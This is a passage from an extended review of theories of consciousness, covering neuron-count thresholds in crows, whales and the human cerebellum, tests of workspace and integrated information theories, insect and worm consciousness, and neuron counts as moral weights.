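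### Tononi's reasons and Aaronson's answers

Tononi's first reason for accepting the conscious grid is that common sense has often been wrong in science. People once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. He argues that a theory of consciousness should fit the facts, whether or not it fits our intuitions about grids.

Aaronson replies that we need some clear cases to know what the word "consciousness" refers to. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, we would replace the thermometer. He thinks a theory has failed in the same way if it implies that a grid of gates is more conscious than a person. In *What is IIT?* (2018), the philosopher Adam Pautz notes that supporters of the theory can treat such results as discoveries, and he doesn't find this kind of objection decisive. The comparison to a thermometer is imperfect, because we can feel that boiling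 water is hot, but nobody can check whether a grid feels anything.

Tononi also argues that the theory explains why we lose consciousness in dreamless sleep and why we can be conscious without a cerebellum. Aaronson thinks this is inconsistent. If we can't rely on common sense to say that a grid is unconscious, he asks, how do we know that the cerebellum is unconscious?

This criticism is only partly right. Evidence from patients shows that their own experience continues without a cerebellum, and Tononi can use this without assuming that the cerebellum feels nothing. The theory correctly implies that the cerebellum isn't part of the system that supports the experiences people report. But this evidence can't establish that every system with a high Φ has experiences, as the grid case requires.

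When we look at a blank wall, we are aware of many locations, each at some distance from the others. Tononi thinks the connections in a network arranged as a grid have the right structure to account for this. He and Boly have since developed the idea, arguing that the causes and effects within a grid are related in the same ways as regions of the space we see. One region can contain another, overlap with it or join it to form a larger one. Many areas at the back of the cortex are laid out as grids, and damage to part of one can remove the corresponding part of what a person sees.

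Tononi and Boly also cite an experiment in which researchers repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together to strengthen the connections between the neurons that respond to them. Afterwards, people saw two other spots, which were further apart, as closer together than they had before the training. These other spots presumably caused the same neural activity as before, so Tononi and Boly attribute the change in perception to the connections. But the researchers inferred that the connections had changed and didn't observe it directly.

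Another prediction is that a grid could support experience even when almost inactive, as long as its units remain able to respond. Some experienced meditators describe a state of vast, empty space without thoughts or objects. In a small exploratory study, their brain waves were weaker in this state than in any other the researchers compared, which might mean their neurons were firing less. This fits the prediction, but recordings from the scalp can't show that the relevant neurons were silent.

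Aaronson objects that feeling something when you see a wall doesn't mean that the wall feels anything. He adds that a rope also looks structured to us, with points to the left and right of one another, yet under the theory a line of gates has almost no consciousness. Tononi could answer that we see a rope as part of a two-dimensional scene, using the same grids in the cortex that we use to see a wall. That would address the rope but not the wall, because if our experience of space depends on grids inside a brain, we can't infer from it what a grid outside a brain would feel.

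Tononi and Boly say that evidence for the theory has to come from adult humans, who can report what they experience. In every such test, the cortex belongs to a living person with a brainstem, memory and a body. These tests can show that people lose consciousness when integration breaks down, but not that integration would produce consciousness on its own. Aaronson allows that a large Φ might be one of many requirements for consciousness. The human evidence is compatible with that weaker claim, which doesn't imply that grids are conscious.

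## Which theories do the whale and bird cases count against?

Birds count heavily against the view that consciousness requires a large number of neurons in the whole brain, and against any theory that requires a six-layered cortex. Whales count against very little. The leading theories in neuroscience are about how neurons interact. What researchers know about bird brains is compatible with all three theories examined here, though nobody has tested some of their main predictions in birds.

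### An argument against a whole-brain threshold

The crow and the human cerebellum together make trouble for any single threshold θ:

1. A connected set of neurons is conscious if and only if it has at least θ neurons.
2. Carrion crows are conscious.
3. A carrion crow's brain has about 1.2 billion neurons.
4. So θ is at most about 1.2 billion.
5. The human cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, and they are not enough for consciousness.
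6. So θ is more than 69 billion.
7. No number is both at most 1.2 billion and more than 69 billion. If the claims about crows and the cerebellum are true, there is no such threshold.

The crow's whole brain has about 1.2 billion neurons if its pallium, which has 672 million, holds 55% of the total, as the raven's does. The argument would still hold if this estimate were ten times too low.

The contradiction doesn't depend on birds, so anyone who doubts that crows are conscious can substitute another brain. A capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion neurons. The accountant who was born without a cerebellum has roughly 17 billion, and she can tell people what she feels. Birds do widen the gap between the two limits, from a factor of about 19 using the capuchin to almost 60.

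A supporter of the threshold could say that it applies only to whole brains, which excludes the cerebellum. They would then have to explain why 1.2 billion neurons are enough in a crow's brain when 69 billion in the human cerebellum are not, and they couldn't do so by neuron count alone, since being a whole brain doesn't depend on the number of neurons. Coma patients are also a problem for this restricted view, because they are unconscious even though their brains still have about 85 billion neurons.

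### Could the cerebellum be conscious?

The claim about the cerebellum is the hardest to establish, because cases of people born without one don't show that a cerebellum could never have experiences of its own. Nobody has a brain that consists only of a working cerebellum. Children with almost no cortex come closest, and researchers disagree about whether they are conscious.

The evidence from patients also has a gap, as *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, a 2019 review, points out. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, seems to change what kinds of thoughts people have and how far those thoughts range over time, but according to the review, there was no known similar study of people with cerebellar damage. Such a study might show that the cerebellum affects conscious thought, but it wouldn't show that the cerebellum is conscious by itself.

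A supporter of a neuron-count threshold could avoid the contradiction by accepting that the cerebellum has experiences that the person can't report. But the cerebellum has enough neurons for 57 separate groups with as many neurons as a crow's brain, and for vastly more groups that overlap. If any connected group above the threshold is conscious, one person's head contains an enormous number of overlapping minds. To avoid this conclusion, the supporter needs a rule for which groups count, and that rule can't come from neuron counts alone. Integrated information theory has such a rule, but it depends on how strongly the neurons affect one another.

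### What whales add

Each conscious animal sets an upper limit on the threshold. The table gives the limits for the whole brain and for the pallium, using the fractionator count for the minke whale.

| If this brain is conscious | Whole-brain threshold is at most | Pallial threshold is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Minke whale | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion |
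| Person born without a cerebellum | about 17 billion | about 16 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 3.7 billion | 1.14 billion |
| Carrion crow | about 1.2 billion | 0.67 billion |

The minke whale barely lowers the whole-brain limit, since one woman's brain had only about 62 billion neurons. It lowers the pallial limit much more, but monkeys lower it further. So even if every whale has fewer neurons than the average human, we could learn little about the threshold from whales that we couldn't learn from a monkey or a crow.

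High neuron counts in whales would be even weaker evidence against a cortical threshold for consciousness. If pilot whales really have 37 billion cortical neurons, a supporter of the threshold would predict that they are conscious, and nearly everyone who studies animal consciousness would agree. The count would be a problem for the threshold only if pilot whales felt nothing, and there is no good reason to think that. It would, however, be a problem for the claim that humans are the most intelligent animals because they have the most cortical neurons.

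### Counting only pallial neurons

Someone who wants to keep a threshold can avoid the contradiction by counting only neurons in the pallium, which leaves out the cerebellum. A threshold of 500 million pallial neurons, for example, would include crows, monkeys, minke whales and people who have lost a hemisphere. It would exclude pigeons, which have about 80 million, but the evidence that pigeons are conscious is weaker.

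Leaving the cerebellum out of the count isn't arbitrary, because the human cases give independent reasons to do so. But the supporter still has to explain why a neuron in the pallium counts and one in the cerebellum doesn't, and the explanation can't be where the neuron is.

If the NCL, which has no layers, contributes to a crow's consciousness, then the pallium's layers can't be what matters. Maldarelli and Güntürkün conclude that, in that case, clusters of neurons can support consciousness as well as a layered cortex can. Connections to the senses and muscles aren't unique to the pallium either. Tononi notes that the cerebellum receives orderly maps of sensory input, controls several outputs and has huge numbers of synapses.

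The cerebellum lacks the long-distance exchange of signals that links areas of the pallium in both mammals and birds. This is the most promising reason to count only pallial neurons, but it concerns wiring rather than number. It also implies that a count should exclude pallial neurons if they lose their connections to each other, and include neurons elsewhere if they have the right connections. Cell type might matter too, but it is also distinct from the number of neurons.

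### Broadcasting and feedback

Two of the main theories of consciousness start from how signals travel through the brain. Supporters of five theories set out their views in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025).

According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. Specialised groups of neurons process sights, sounds and movements at the same time, without consciousness. Neurons with long fibres connect these groups into a shared workspace. If a signal is strong enough and receives enough attention, workspace neurons amplify it and send it across the brain, where other systems can use it for memory, speech or planning. This sudden jump in activity is called ignition, and the resulting pattern has to last at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. The workspace can handle only one item at a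 time, so people may miss a clearly visible object while attending to something else.

Stanislas Dehaene, who helped develop the theory, thinks the same mechanism exists in other species and cites the crow experiment as evidence of a threshold for ignition. This threshold is the level of activity a signal must reach, and it doesn't set a minimum number of neurons for an animal.

According to recurrent processing theory, experience begins earlier. When someone looks at a picture, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, which pick out features such as colour and motion within about 100 milliseconds. Victor Lamme, who proposed the theory, argues that this sweep is unconscious even if it reaches frontal areas that prepare movements. The person sees the picture only when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones, which lets the brain combine the separate features into objects.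 If the exchange spreads to frontal areas, the person can also remember the picture and report it.

Lamme's evidence includes recordings from animals that showed this feedback when awake but not under anaesthesia. His theory doesn't require attention or report, and he allows that even insects might have the basic mechanism.

The two theories therefore differ over what the crow experiment could show. Storm, Klink and colleagues (2024) explain in *An integrative, multiscale view on neural theories of consciousness* that supporters of workspace theory have mostly tried to account for access consciousness, and typically don't regard phenomenal consciousness as separate. On the workspace view, a crow that can hold a sighting in mind and use it flexibly is conscious of what it saw. On Lamme's view, the crow might consciously see the square before its NCL becomes involved. Recordings from the NCL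 would then tell us about the crow's access to its experience, and a test of his theory would need recordings from the crow's visual areas.

### A wiring diagram for the pigeon

Workspace theory predicts that a conscious bird has central regions that connect its specialised areas. In *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues (2013) looked for such regions in the pigeon. They collected results from more than 40 years of experiments that used tracer chemicals to follow nerve fibres. They divided one side of the forebrain into 52 regions and found evidence of 344 one-way connections between them, about 13% of the 2,652 possible.

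To find the most central regions, they calculated how often each one lies on the shortest route between two others:

BC(h) = sum of g(h) / g over all pairs of other regions

For each pair of regions, g is the number of shortest routes between them, and g(h) is the number that pass through region h. If three of the four shortest routes between two regions pass through the NCL, that pair adds 0.75 to the NCL's score.

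The team called five regions hubs because they had the highest scores and ranked in the top ten for both incoming and outgoing connections. These hubs are the NCL, two parts of the arcopallium that help control movement, an area next to the hippocampus, and an area with connections like those of the mammalian cingulate cortex. Most have counterparts among the hubs of cat, monkey or human brains. The NCL and the two movement areas also connect with one another especially densely.

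The pigeon's network also resembled a mammal's in having tight local groups with short routes between them. The researchers measured this by comparing it with random networks in which every region kept its number of connections. The pigeon's regions were more clustered (0.365 against 0.251), while its average route was only slightly longer (2.40 steps against 2.31):

(0.365 / 0.251) / (2.40 / 2.31) ≈ 1.40

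The pigeon's score falls between those of the cat (1.30) and the macaque (1.71). But it was only 1.04 when the researchers used random networks that matched just the total number of regions and connections, so the resemblance depends on which random networks are used for comparison. The evidence for hubs is stronger, because the researchers identified much the same regions using several different measures.

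A pigeon has this network with only 80 million pallial neurons. If a workspace is what consciousness requires, an animal may need far fewer neurons than a crow has. But a map of fibres can't show whether ignition happens, and this one omits the strength of the connections. It also covers the pigeon rather than the crow, and *Connectomes*, a 2023 review, describes it as the only such map available for any bird.

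### What is missing for birds

Recording several brain areas at once would give better evidence for a workspace in birds. Mudrik and colleagues describe such an experiment in macaques, which reported whether they had seen a faint dot while researchers recorded from two visual areas and the prefrontal cortex. The visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported the dot. The prefrontal neurons ignited only when the monkeys reported a dot, including when there was none. According to Maldarelli and Güntürkün, workspace theory predicts the same pattern in crows, but nobody yet knows how activity outside the NCL differs between squares a crow reports and squares it misses.

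Birds have the two-way connections that recurrent processing theory requires. In Shanahan and colleagues' data, for example, part of the pigeon's main visual area sends fibres to a neighbouring region and receives fibres back. But we lack evidence that the return signals affect what a bird sees. Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest testing this by using light to switch the feedback on and off. If crows still reported faint squares normally with the feedback in their visual areas switched off, that would be a serious problem for Lamme's theory.

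Integrated information theory makes the least certain prediction. Nobody can calculate Φ for a bird's brain, and Maldarelli and Güntürkün report that researchers have measured PCI in rats and mice but not yet in birds. They also say no one has found in birds the kind of grid that the theory associates with experience. In the mouse cortex, small columns of particular cell types form a honeycomb pattern. The bird's sensory pallium has columns too, but no one knows whether they form a grid, or whether such grids have anything to do with consciousness.

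A good first test would be to measure PCI in crows when they are awake, in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. If PCI fell in the last two states, as it does in people, this would suggest that a brain without a six-layered cortex can integrate information in a similar way. If it stayed the same, either PCI would be a poor guide to consciousness in birds or the theory would be wrong about what changes when consciousness is lost.

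### What is missing for whales

Whales are harder to study because researchers can no longer inject tracers into living animals. In *The prefrontal cortex of the bottlenose dolphin*, Gerussi, Graïc and colleagues (2023) instead used MRI to measure how water moves along nerve fibres, and inferred the fibres' paths from that movement. They compared scans of three preserved dolphin brains with scans of five living people.

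In other mammals, the prefrontal cortex gets much of its input from the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus. The team followed fibres from this nucleus and found that many reached an area at the front and side of the dolphin's cortex. They then traced this area's connections to the temporal lobe, the cingulate cortex, deeper structures and the other hemisphere. The pattern was similar to the one they found in people.

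This is reasonable evidence that dolphins have something like a prefrontal cortex, which workspace theory would expect in a conscious mammal. But tracing the fibres back to the nucleus wasn't an independent check, because the team had used fibres from that nucleus to define the area. Two of the three brains were also scanned about 20 years after the animals died. *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals*, a 2020 review, says that scans of dead brains can be as good as scans of living ones if researchers make them soon after removing the brain. But Gerussi and colleagues found no substantial loss of signal in their scans.

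The method also can't show which way signals travel along a fibre, so it can't distinguish feedback from feedforward connections. Dolphins very likely have both, as other mammals do, but these scans don't add to the evidence.

The table shows how far the evidence goes for each theory.

| Theory | Main requirement | Birds | Whales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | Central network that broadcasts information | Hubs in the pigeon, and NCL activity that follows a crow's report | Probable prefrontal area in three dolphins |
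| Recurrent processing | Feedback between sensory areas | Two-way connections, but no test of what they do | Likely from other mammals, but no direct test |
| Integrated information | High Φ | No Φ or PCI data | Apparently no Φ or PCI data |

None of the three theories requires a particular number of neurons. But birds count against versions that require specific parts of the mammalian cortex, because birds lack those parts. Dehaene and Lamme can avoid this problem if they define their mechanisms by function.

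### A direct test in people

We can't use evidence from birds to decide which theory is right if researchers haven't settled the question for humans. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested the two theories against each other. Before the experiment, supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

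The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes, each for half a second, one second or a second and a half. The pictures were easy to see and faced left, right or forwards. Participants watched for a few targets, so the team could separate brain activity related to seeing a picture from activity related to the task. The team used functional MRI with 120 people, magnetic recordings from outside the head with 102, and electrodes already in the brains of 34 epilepsy patients.

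| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | Mostly at the back of the cortex | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Type of picture in both, but direction clearly only at the back |
| What happens while the picture is visible? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Prefrontal activity jumps when it appears and again when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back, but no second prefrontal jump |
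| Which areas synchronise? | Visual areas, for as long as the picture is visible | Visual areas and prefrontal cortex, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, and mixed results for the prefrontal cortex |

With the implanted electrodes, a computer could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using signals from the back of the cortex and about 70% using prefrontal signals. Guessing would give 50%. It could also use signals from the back of the cortex, but not prefrontal signals, to tell which way a face was pointing. Adding prefrontal signals to those from the back didn't improve accuracy.

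The missing second jump is the most serious problem for workspace theory. People notice when a picture disappears, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 prefrontal electrode sites showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis. Many of them had responded when the same picture appeared, so weak equipment is an unlikely explanation. The missing information about direction is less serious, because Ferrante and colleagues did not record from single neurons. In one monkey experiment that Mudrik and colleagues describe, finer recordings from the prefrontal cortex did reveal which picture the animal had seen.

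The main problem for integrated information theory is the lack of lasting synchrony, because the theory says that connections between neurons determine what a person experiences. The method may explain this failure, since only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas. The theory correctly predicted lasting activity, but only 25 of 657 sites at the back of the cortex showed it.

Ferrante and colleagues didn't declare a winner. They point out that they tested where each theory locates consciousness in the human brain, so supporters could change the location and keep the central idea. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) adds that other theories share some of the predictions. Recurrent processing theory, for instance, also predicts that visual experience depends on the back of the cortex.

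The results make the crow evidence a little weaker. The prefrontal cortex, the NCL's counterpart in people, encoded the type of picture but not all the details the participants saw. NCL neurons might similarly encode the answer "square" or "no square" without encoding much of what the crow experiences. The next round of tests won't settle this, because its protocol (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) is for mice and non-human primates.

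### Is complexity the wrong thing to look for?

In *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity* (2026), Schleisman and Levin argue that looking for consciousness in complexity may be a mistake. Although they wrote for AI researchers, they compare humans with one another, because human brains and abilities vary enormously and comparing species would require assumptions about which ones are conscious. They find no clear link between complexity and consciousness.

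Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, yet described a rich inner life. A woman known as EG was born without a left temporal lobe, which most people need for language. She finished graduate school and learned Russian so well that she has dreamed in it. Colour-blind people receive less varied information from their eyes, but nobody thinks they are less conscious. Behaviour can also mislead. An alien who saw only warehouse staff following a scanner's instructions might conclude that humans are simple. Schleisman and Levin suggest looking instead at the brainstem and the sense of the body's internal state, since they know of no one who has reached adulthood without a brainstem.

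The best reply is that neural complexity and Φ depend on how neurons interact, not on how many senses someone has or how varied their behaviour is. Keller's cortex could have had highly varied and integrated activity without any input from her eyes or ears. EG was missing one part of a large network, and the theories don't require every part.

A fairer test is to follow one person as they lose and regain consciousness. Storm and colleagues report that scientists with different theories and methods have found that measures of complexity fall when people lose consciousness and rise when it returns. Changes in PCI, one such measure, accompany the loss and return of feedback between neurons, which gives supporters of complexity and supporters of recurrent processing some common ground. The brainstem's role is compatible with this explanation if it keeps the cortex in a state where such activity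 is possible.

Schleisman and Levin also object that complexity has no good definition in this context, and that being hard to compress isn't enough to make something complex. PCI partly avoids this problem, because random activity doesn't score highly. But the objection still applies to anyone who calls one species' brain more complex than another's without saying how. Gerussi and colleagues report that a bottlenose dolphin's cortex has about 50% more surface area than a human's, but that its structure is much the same from one area to the next. Whether the dolphin's brain is more or less complex than ours depends on whether complexity means a larger folded surface or a greater variety of areas.

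## Could counts still set a minimum or a degree?

Consciousness probably requires some minimum number of neurons, because everything a brain does takes neurons. But if bees are conscious, the minimum is below a million, and every whale, bird and human has far more than that. The case for using counts to measure degrees of consciousness is weaker. Counts give some indication of how much information an animal can process, but nobody has shown that they measure how much it feels.

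### A brain with fewer than a million neurons

A honeybee's brain has fewer than a million neurons, while a mouse's has 68 million. *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (Klein and Barron, 2016) argues that the bee has enough neurons for subjective experience.

They start with vertebrates. Like Merker, they think the capacity for experience depends on the midbrain and other structures beneath the cortex, while the cortex mainly affects what a person experiences. These structures combine information about the animal's surroundings, its bodily needs and its past into one model of the animal in its environment.

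The model helps with two problems that every active animal faces. When its view changes, it has to work out whether something moved or it moved itself. It also has to settle on one action when its needs conflict, for example when there is food close to a predator. Klein and Barron think that an animal whose brain solves these problems in a single model has a point of view, and therefore experience. They find the same jobs done in the insect brain:

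| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the animal's position and movement | Roof of the midbrain | Central complex |
| Learning what things mean for the animal | Parts of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Weighing needs and choosing an action | Hypothalamus and basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, with small clusters of neurons that signal hunger, arousal and reward |

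Insects do some of these jobs with very few cells. The nucleus accumbens, part of the human reward system, is larger than a bee's entire brain, but a bee performs similar functions with a few widely branching neurons. Klein and Barron accept that large brains are probably more precise, store more and cope better with damage, but they deny that any of this is necessary for experience.

In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) propose that the shared model lets an animal compare possible actions. A foraging bee has to choose between nectar and pollen, save enough energy to get home and avoid predators, and her foraging is useful only if she returns to the hive. To compare her options, her brain must first put sights, needs and memories into common terms. Klein and Barron call the system that does this a phenomenal interface.

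If they are right, any whole-brain threshold for consciousness must be below a million neurons, which is less than a thousandth of the limit set by the carrion crow.

### Is the bee only a clever machine?

Merker didn't think his theory applied to insects. He believed that the separate segments of an insect's body determine its actions without central control. Klein and Barron reply that this view is out of date, because a small injury near the central complex can leave an insect unable to start any action on its own.

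Other critics doubt that this kind of processing is enough for experience. Bees might do everything Klein and Barron describe and feel nothing, which would make them "natural zombies", in the philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson's phrase. *Insect consciousness* (Klein and Barron 2016), a response to 19 commentaries, replies that being able to imagine such a creature proves little. That is fair, but it gives no positive reason to think bees have experiences. That reason comes from Merker's theory, and the 2025 paper openly assumes that activity in certain kinds of brain structure is sufficient for consciousness. Anyone who thinks that children born with almost no cortex feel nothing will not accept the argument for bees.

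Key (2016) proposes that a conscious brain also needs "observer" networks that represent its own processing of sensory information. Klein and Barron think this comes close to putting a second brain inside the first. They add that if such a network only has to summarise sensory signals or feed information back, insects already have one.

*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* raises a different problem, which is that the mammalian spinal cord contains overlapping maps of different bodily senses but feels nothing. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks sensory maps are enough for consciousness. It is a weaker objection to Klein and Barron, who also require needs, memory and the choice of actions to come together in the same system.

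Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who think most vertebrates have experiences, were undecided about insects because of their low neuron counts. Using this doubt as evidence that consciousness requires a minimum count would be circular, because the doubt is itself based on the count.

Chittka, Skeels and colleagues review newer evidence on emotion, attention, prediction, active sleep and how insects distinguish themselves from others in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025), but they accept that there is still no formal certainty that insects are conscious. A limit of a million neurons is therefore much less secure than one of 1.2 billion, the crow's count.

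### The worm with 302 neurons

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, is a harder case. The hermaphrodite, the more common sex, has 302 neurons in total, according to Animal Ethics' *Invertebrate sentience*, and only some of them are in its brain.

Klein and Barron don't think the worm is conscious. It can learn, remember and combine signals from several senses, but it can't tell where things are in relation to itself. A hungry worm moves more and searches at random, whereas a hungry ant or bee returns to where it found food before. In their 2025 paper, they add that the worm's drives mostly run side by side and suppress one another, so its nervous system never has to put them into common terms.

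These reasons are about what the worm's nervous system does. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and hunt actively, but Klein and Barron exclude them too, because each sense organ steers its own part of the body. Giving the jellyfish more neurons of the same kind wouldn't change that.

A well-known review applied the usual tests for animal consciousness to octopuses, crabs and their relatives, looking for pain-related behaviour and brain features. It found strong evidence that many of them have feelings. According to Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews applied the same markers to the worm *C. elegans* and found "substantial evidence" there too.

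Andrews, in *New paper in Mind & Language*, sees three options: accept that the worm is conscious, reject the particular markers, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She chooses the last because she thinks answering that question requires a secure theory of consciousness. In the meantime, she would have researchers assume that all animals are conscious and study how their experiences differ. That assumption may be productive, but it isn't evidence that 302 neurons are enough for consciousness.

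Brown and Birch defend a version of the second response in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*. One common marker is a trade-off, as when an animal puts up with something unpleasant to reach food. *C. elegans* makes simple trade-offs, and critics say its mechanism is probably too simple for experience. Brown and Birch conclude that some trade-offs are better evidence than others, depending on what the animal weighs up and how its nervous system does it. This reply is reasonable if "too simple" describes the mechanism, but it is circular too if the phrase only means "has too few neurons".

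In an essay quoted in Closer to Truth's *Andrews's Consciousness Without Complex Brains*, Andrews and the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggest that sentience may have evolved three times, in arthropods such as insects and crabs, in cephalopods such as octopuses, and in vertebrates. They can't rule out that it evolved only once, in the last common ancestor of humans, bees and octopuses, a tiny worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. If that animal was sentient, they argue, sentience doesn't require many of the brain features that theorists consider essential, presumably including a large number of neurons.

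The claim that consciousness correlates with neuron number is hard to test because we have few independent cases to learn from, three if consciousness arose three times and only one if it arose once.

### What a minimum could and couldn't do

Even if no number of neurons guarantees consciousness, particular abilities need a minimum number. Shriver uses pain as an example. An animal in pain seems to need some representation of where its body is, some way to register how bad the pain is, and some connection to its behaviour, all of which take neurons.

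A rough calculation shows how low the minimum for one such ability might be. To tell s situations apart, a set of n neurons that are each either on or off needs at least s different patterns:

2^n ≥ s

Suppose an animal has to represent 10,000 places and four levels of hunger, which makes 40,000 combinations. Sixteen neurons that are each on or off are enough, because they have 65,536 possible patterns, while 15 have only 32,768. *C. elegans* has many times that many neurons, but on Klein and Barron's account it lacks the senses and wiring to represent places at all.

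A real circuit would need far more than 16 neurons, because neurons are unreliable and a brain has to update the information and act on it as well as hold it. Nobody has worked out how many more, and the number could differ between groups of animals. An insect may handle hunger with a few cells where a mammal uses thousands, so a minimum based on mammals would be too high for insects. The theories don't set a higher minimum either, because a handful of neurons can meet the stated requirements of several of them, as the small network argument shows.

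If Klein and Barron are right about both the bee and the worm, the smallest conscious brain could have anywhere from a few hundred neurons to just under a million. A threshold in that range can't separate a goldcrest, which has 164 million, from a whale.

### From counts to moral weight

The degree claim has practical consequences because some people use neuron counts to estimate moral weight, meaning how much one individual's interests count compared with another's. The simplest version sets the weight of an animal x at

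w(x) = N(x) / N(human)

A chicken has about 220 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so a chicken's weight is about 1/390. Shriver works through a choice between improving the lives of ten humans and 5,000 chickens by two units of welfare each. The humans gain 20 units. He puts the chickens' gain at 12.82 after weighting and concludes that the humans should come first. But he appears to have counted one unit per chicken instead of two:

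5,000 × 2 × 1/390 ≈ 25.6

The chickens should come first on this method. The slip doesn't affect his wider argument about whether the method makes sense. He found few explicit arguments for it and examined three in detail.

The argument from intelligence holds that animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, and that more intelligent animals have greater moral weight. Shriver thinks the first claim is roughly true but uncertain, since the speed and number of connections also matter. He finds the second much weaker. Most people don't think a child's pain matters less because the child would do worse on an intelligence test. Intelligence might even make some suffering easier to bear. A person having a tooth drilled knows it will soon be over, but an animal in similar pain may not.

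The second argument is that more neurons produce "more consciousness", or stronger pleasure and pain. Shriver replies by imagining a small network in which a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire, replaces one direct connection. The network now has 62.5% more neurons but responds to every input exactly as before, so it seems absurd to say that it has 62.5% more moral weight.

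Shriver accepts that brains tend to eliminate neurons that do nothing useful, so extra neurons in a real animal usually contribute something, but they might only sharpen the animal's eyesight. Even in the areas that handle feelings, extra neurons could either extend the range of feeling, so that the worst pain becomes worse, or divide the same range into finer steps, a distinction Shriver takes from the philosopher Henry Shevlin. Only the first would clearly increase how much an animal can suffer, and there is no particular reason to assume that this happens.

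The evidence from people doesn't support the second argument either. One study found that people who were more sensitive to heat and cold had a thicker cortex in an area that processes touch. But people with chronic pain often have less tissue in areas researchers associate with pain. In 2013, researchers trained software to tell from a brain scan whether someone was in acute physical pain, and it was right more than 90% of the time. The software relied on some areas becoming less active and others more active. If pain simply grew with the number of active neurons, the areas that became less active shouldn't have helped.

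The third argument is that if each morally important ability requires a certain processing capacity, an animal with more neurons has probably reached more of these minimums. Rethink Priorities, in its summary of Shriver's report, responds by pointing to bees, which can recognise by sight an object they have only touched, and by touch one they have only seen. They also adapt flexibly to new tasks and seem to play. Researchers had thought such abilities required a large brain. If the abilities are what matter, testing for them is better than guessing from a neuron count.

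This reply is convincing for bees, which researchers have studied for decades, but less useful for a minke whale, which nobody can train. Where there are no tests, a count might still be better than nothing. Shriver's conclusion allows for this. He thinks neuron counts shouldn't be the only measure of moral weight, but recommends including them in a combined score.

### The best case for using counts

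Economists usually add up only human welfare when they compare policies, which gives every animal a weight of zero. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears suggested using neuron counts to include animals, much as economists use consumption as a proxy for human wellbeing. Shriver agrees that this would probably be an improvement. A neuron count would be less accurate than zero only if it gave an animal more than twice its correct weight, which is unlikely when the method gives a chicken 1/390 of a human's weight.

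The philosopher William MacAskill proposed counts as a "very rough heuristic" in his book *What We Owe the Future*. He reasons that pain results from activity in neurons, so it shouldn't matter whether a given number of neurons belong to one human or to several hundred chickens. This assumes that each neuron adds the same amount wherever it is. Shriver objects that a single neuron could work equally well in a circuit for pain, for pleasure or for neither, so one more neuron has no value of its own.

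Fabiano gives a more cautious defence in *Vertebrate neuron counts*, whose estimates helped to shape the book's discussion of animals. We can't measure moral status directly, but many philosophers link it to cognitive capacity, and he argues that neuron count is the best available proxy for intelligence. He accepts that behaviour and neuroscience would often be better guides to a particular species, but nobody could study every vertebrate species that way.

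His estimates also show how little data there is:

| Group | Average neurons | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wild birds | 575 million | Four species of about average weight |
| Wild mammals today | 234 million | The guinea pig |
| Fish | 20 million | One small reef fish, assuming half its brain cells are neurons |
| Amphibians | 9.8 million | A count of one frog species from 1969 |
| Reptiles | 4.4 million | Three small lizards |

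Fabiano multiplied these averages by estimates of how many animals there are. Fish have 91.3% of all the neurons in living vertebrates, humans 4% and farmed animals 0.2%. If he had used the zebrafish, with 5 million neurons, as the typical fish, fish would still have over 70%.

Someone who adds up moral weights by neuron count should therefore conclude that most of what matters morally among vertebrates happens to fish, mainly small ones that live at least 200 metres below the surface. That could be true, but it doesn't follow from the defence based on intelligence, because a billion fish with 20 million neurons each are no more intelligent than one of them. To add their neurons together, we have to assume that each fish has some experience in proportion to its neuron count, which is the claim in dispute.

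### Two whales' worth of humans, or half of one?

The whale and elephant counts change greatly depending on which neurons we include. The table weights each animal by its neuron count, with a human set at 1. It uses 86 billion neurons for the human brain and 16 billion for the human cortex, and treats the raven's pallium as its cortex.

| Animal | Whole brain | Cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 3.0 | 0.35 |
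| Human | 1 | 1 |
| Minke whale | 0.67 | 0.2 by the 2025 count, 0.8 by the 2007 count |
| Raven | 0.03 | 0.08 |

An elephant counts for as much as three people if we weight animals by neurons in the whole brain, but only slightly more than a third as much as one person if we use cortical neurons. The minke whale ranks below the elephant if we use the 2025 cortical count and above it if we use the 2007 one. The raven stays last, but its weight triples when we count neurons in the pallium instead of the whole brain.

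Suppose we can spare either one person or four minkes the same amount of pain. If the person's weight is 1, the whales' combined weight is 2.7 by whole-brain neurons, 0.8 by the 2025 cortical count and 3.2 by the 2007 count. The person comes first only on the 2025 count, so the choice of count decides whom we spare. The 2007 comparison slightly overstates the whales' weight, because the same method gives people a higher count, about 20 billion cortical neurons. With that figure, each minke's weight is 0.64 and the four together come to 2.6.

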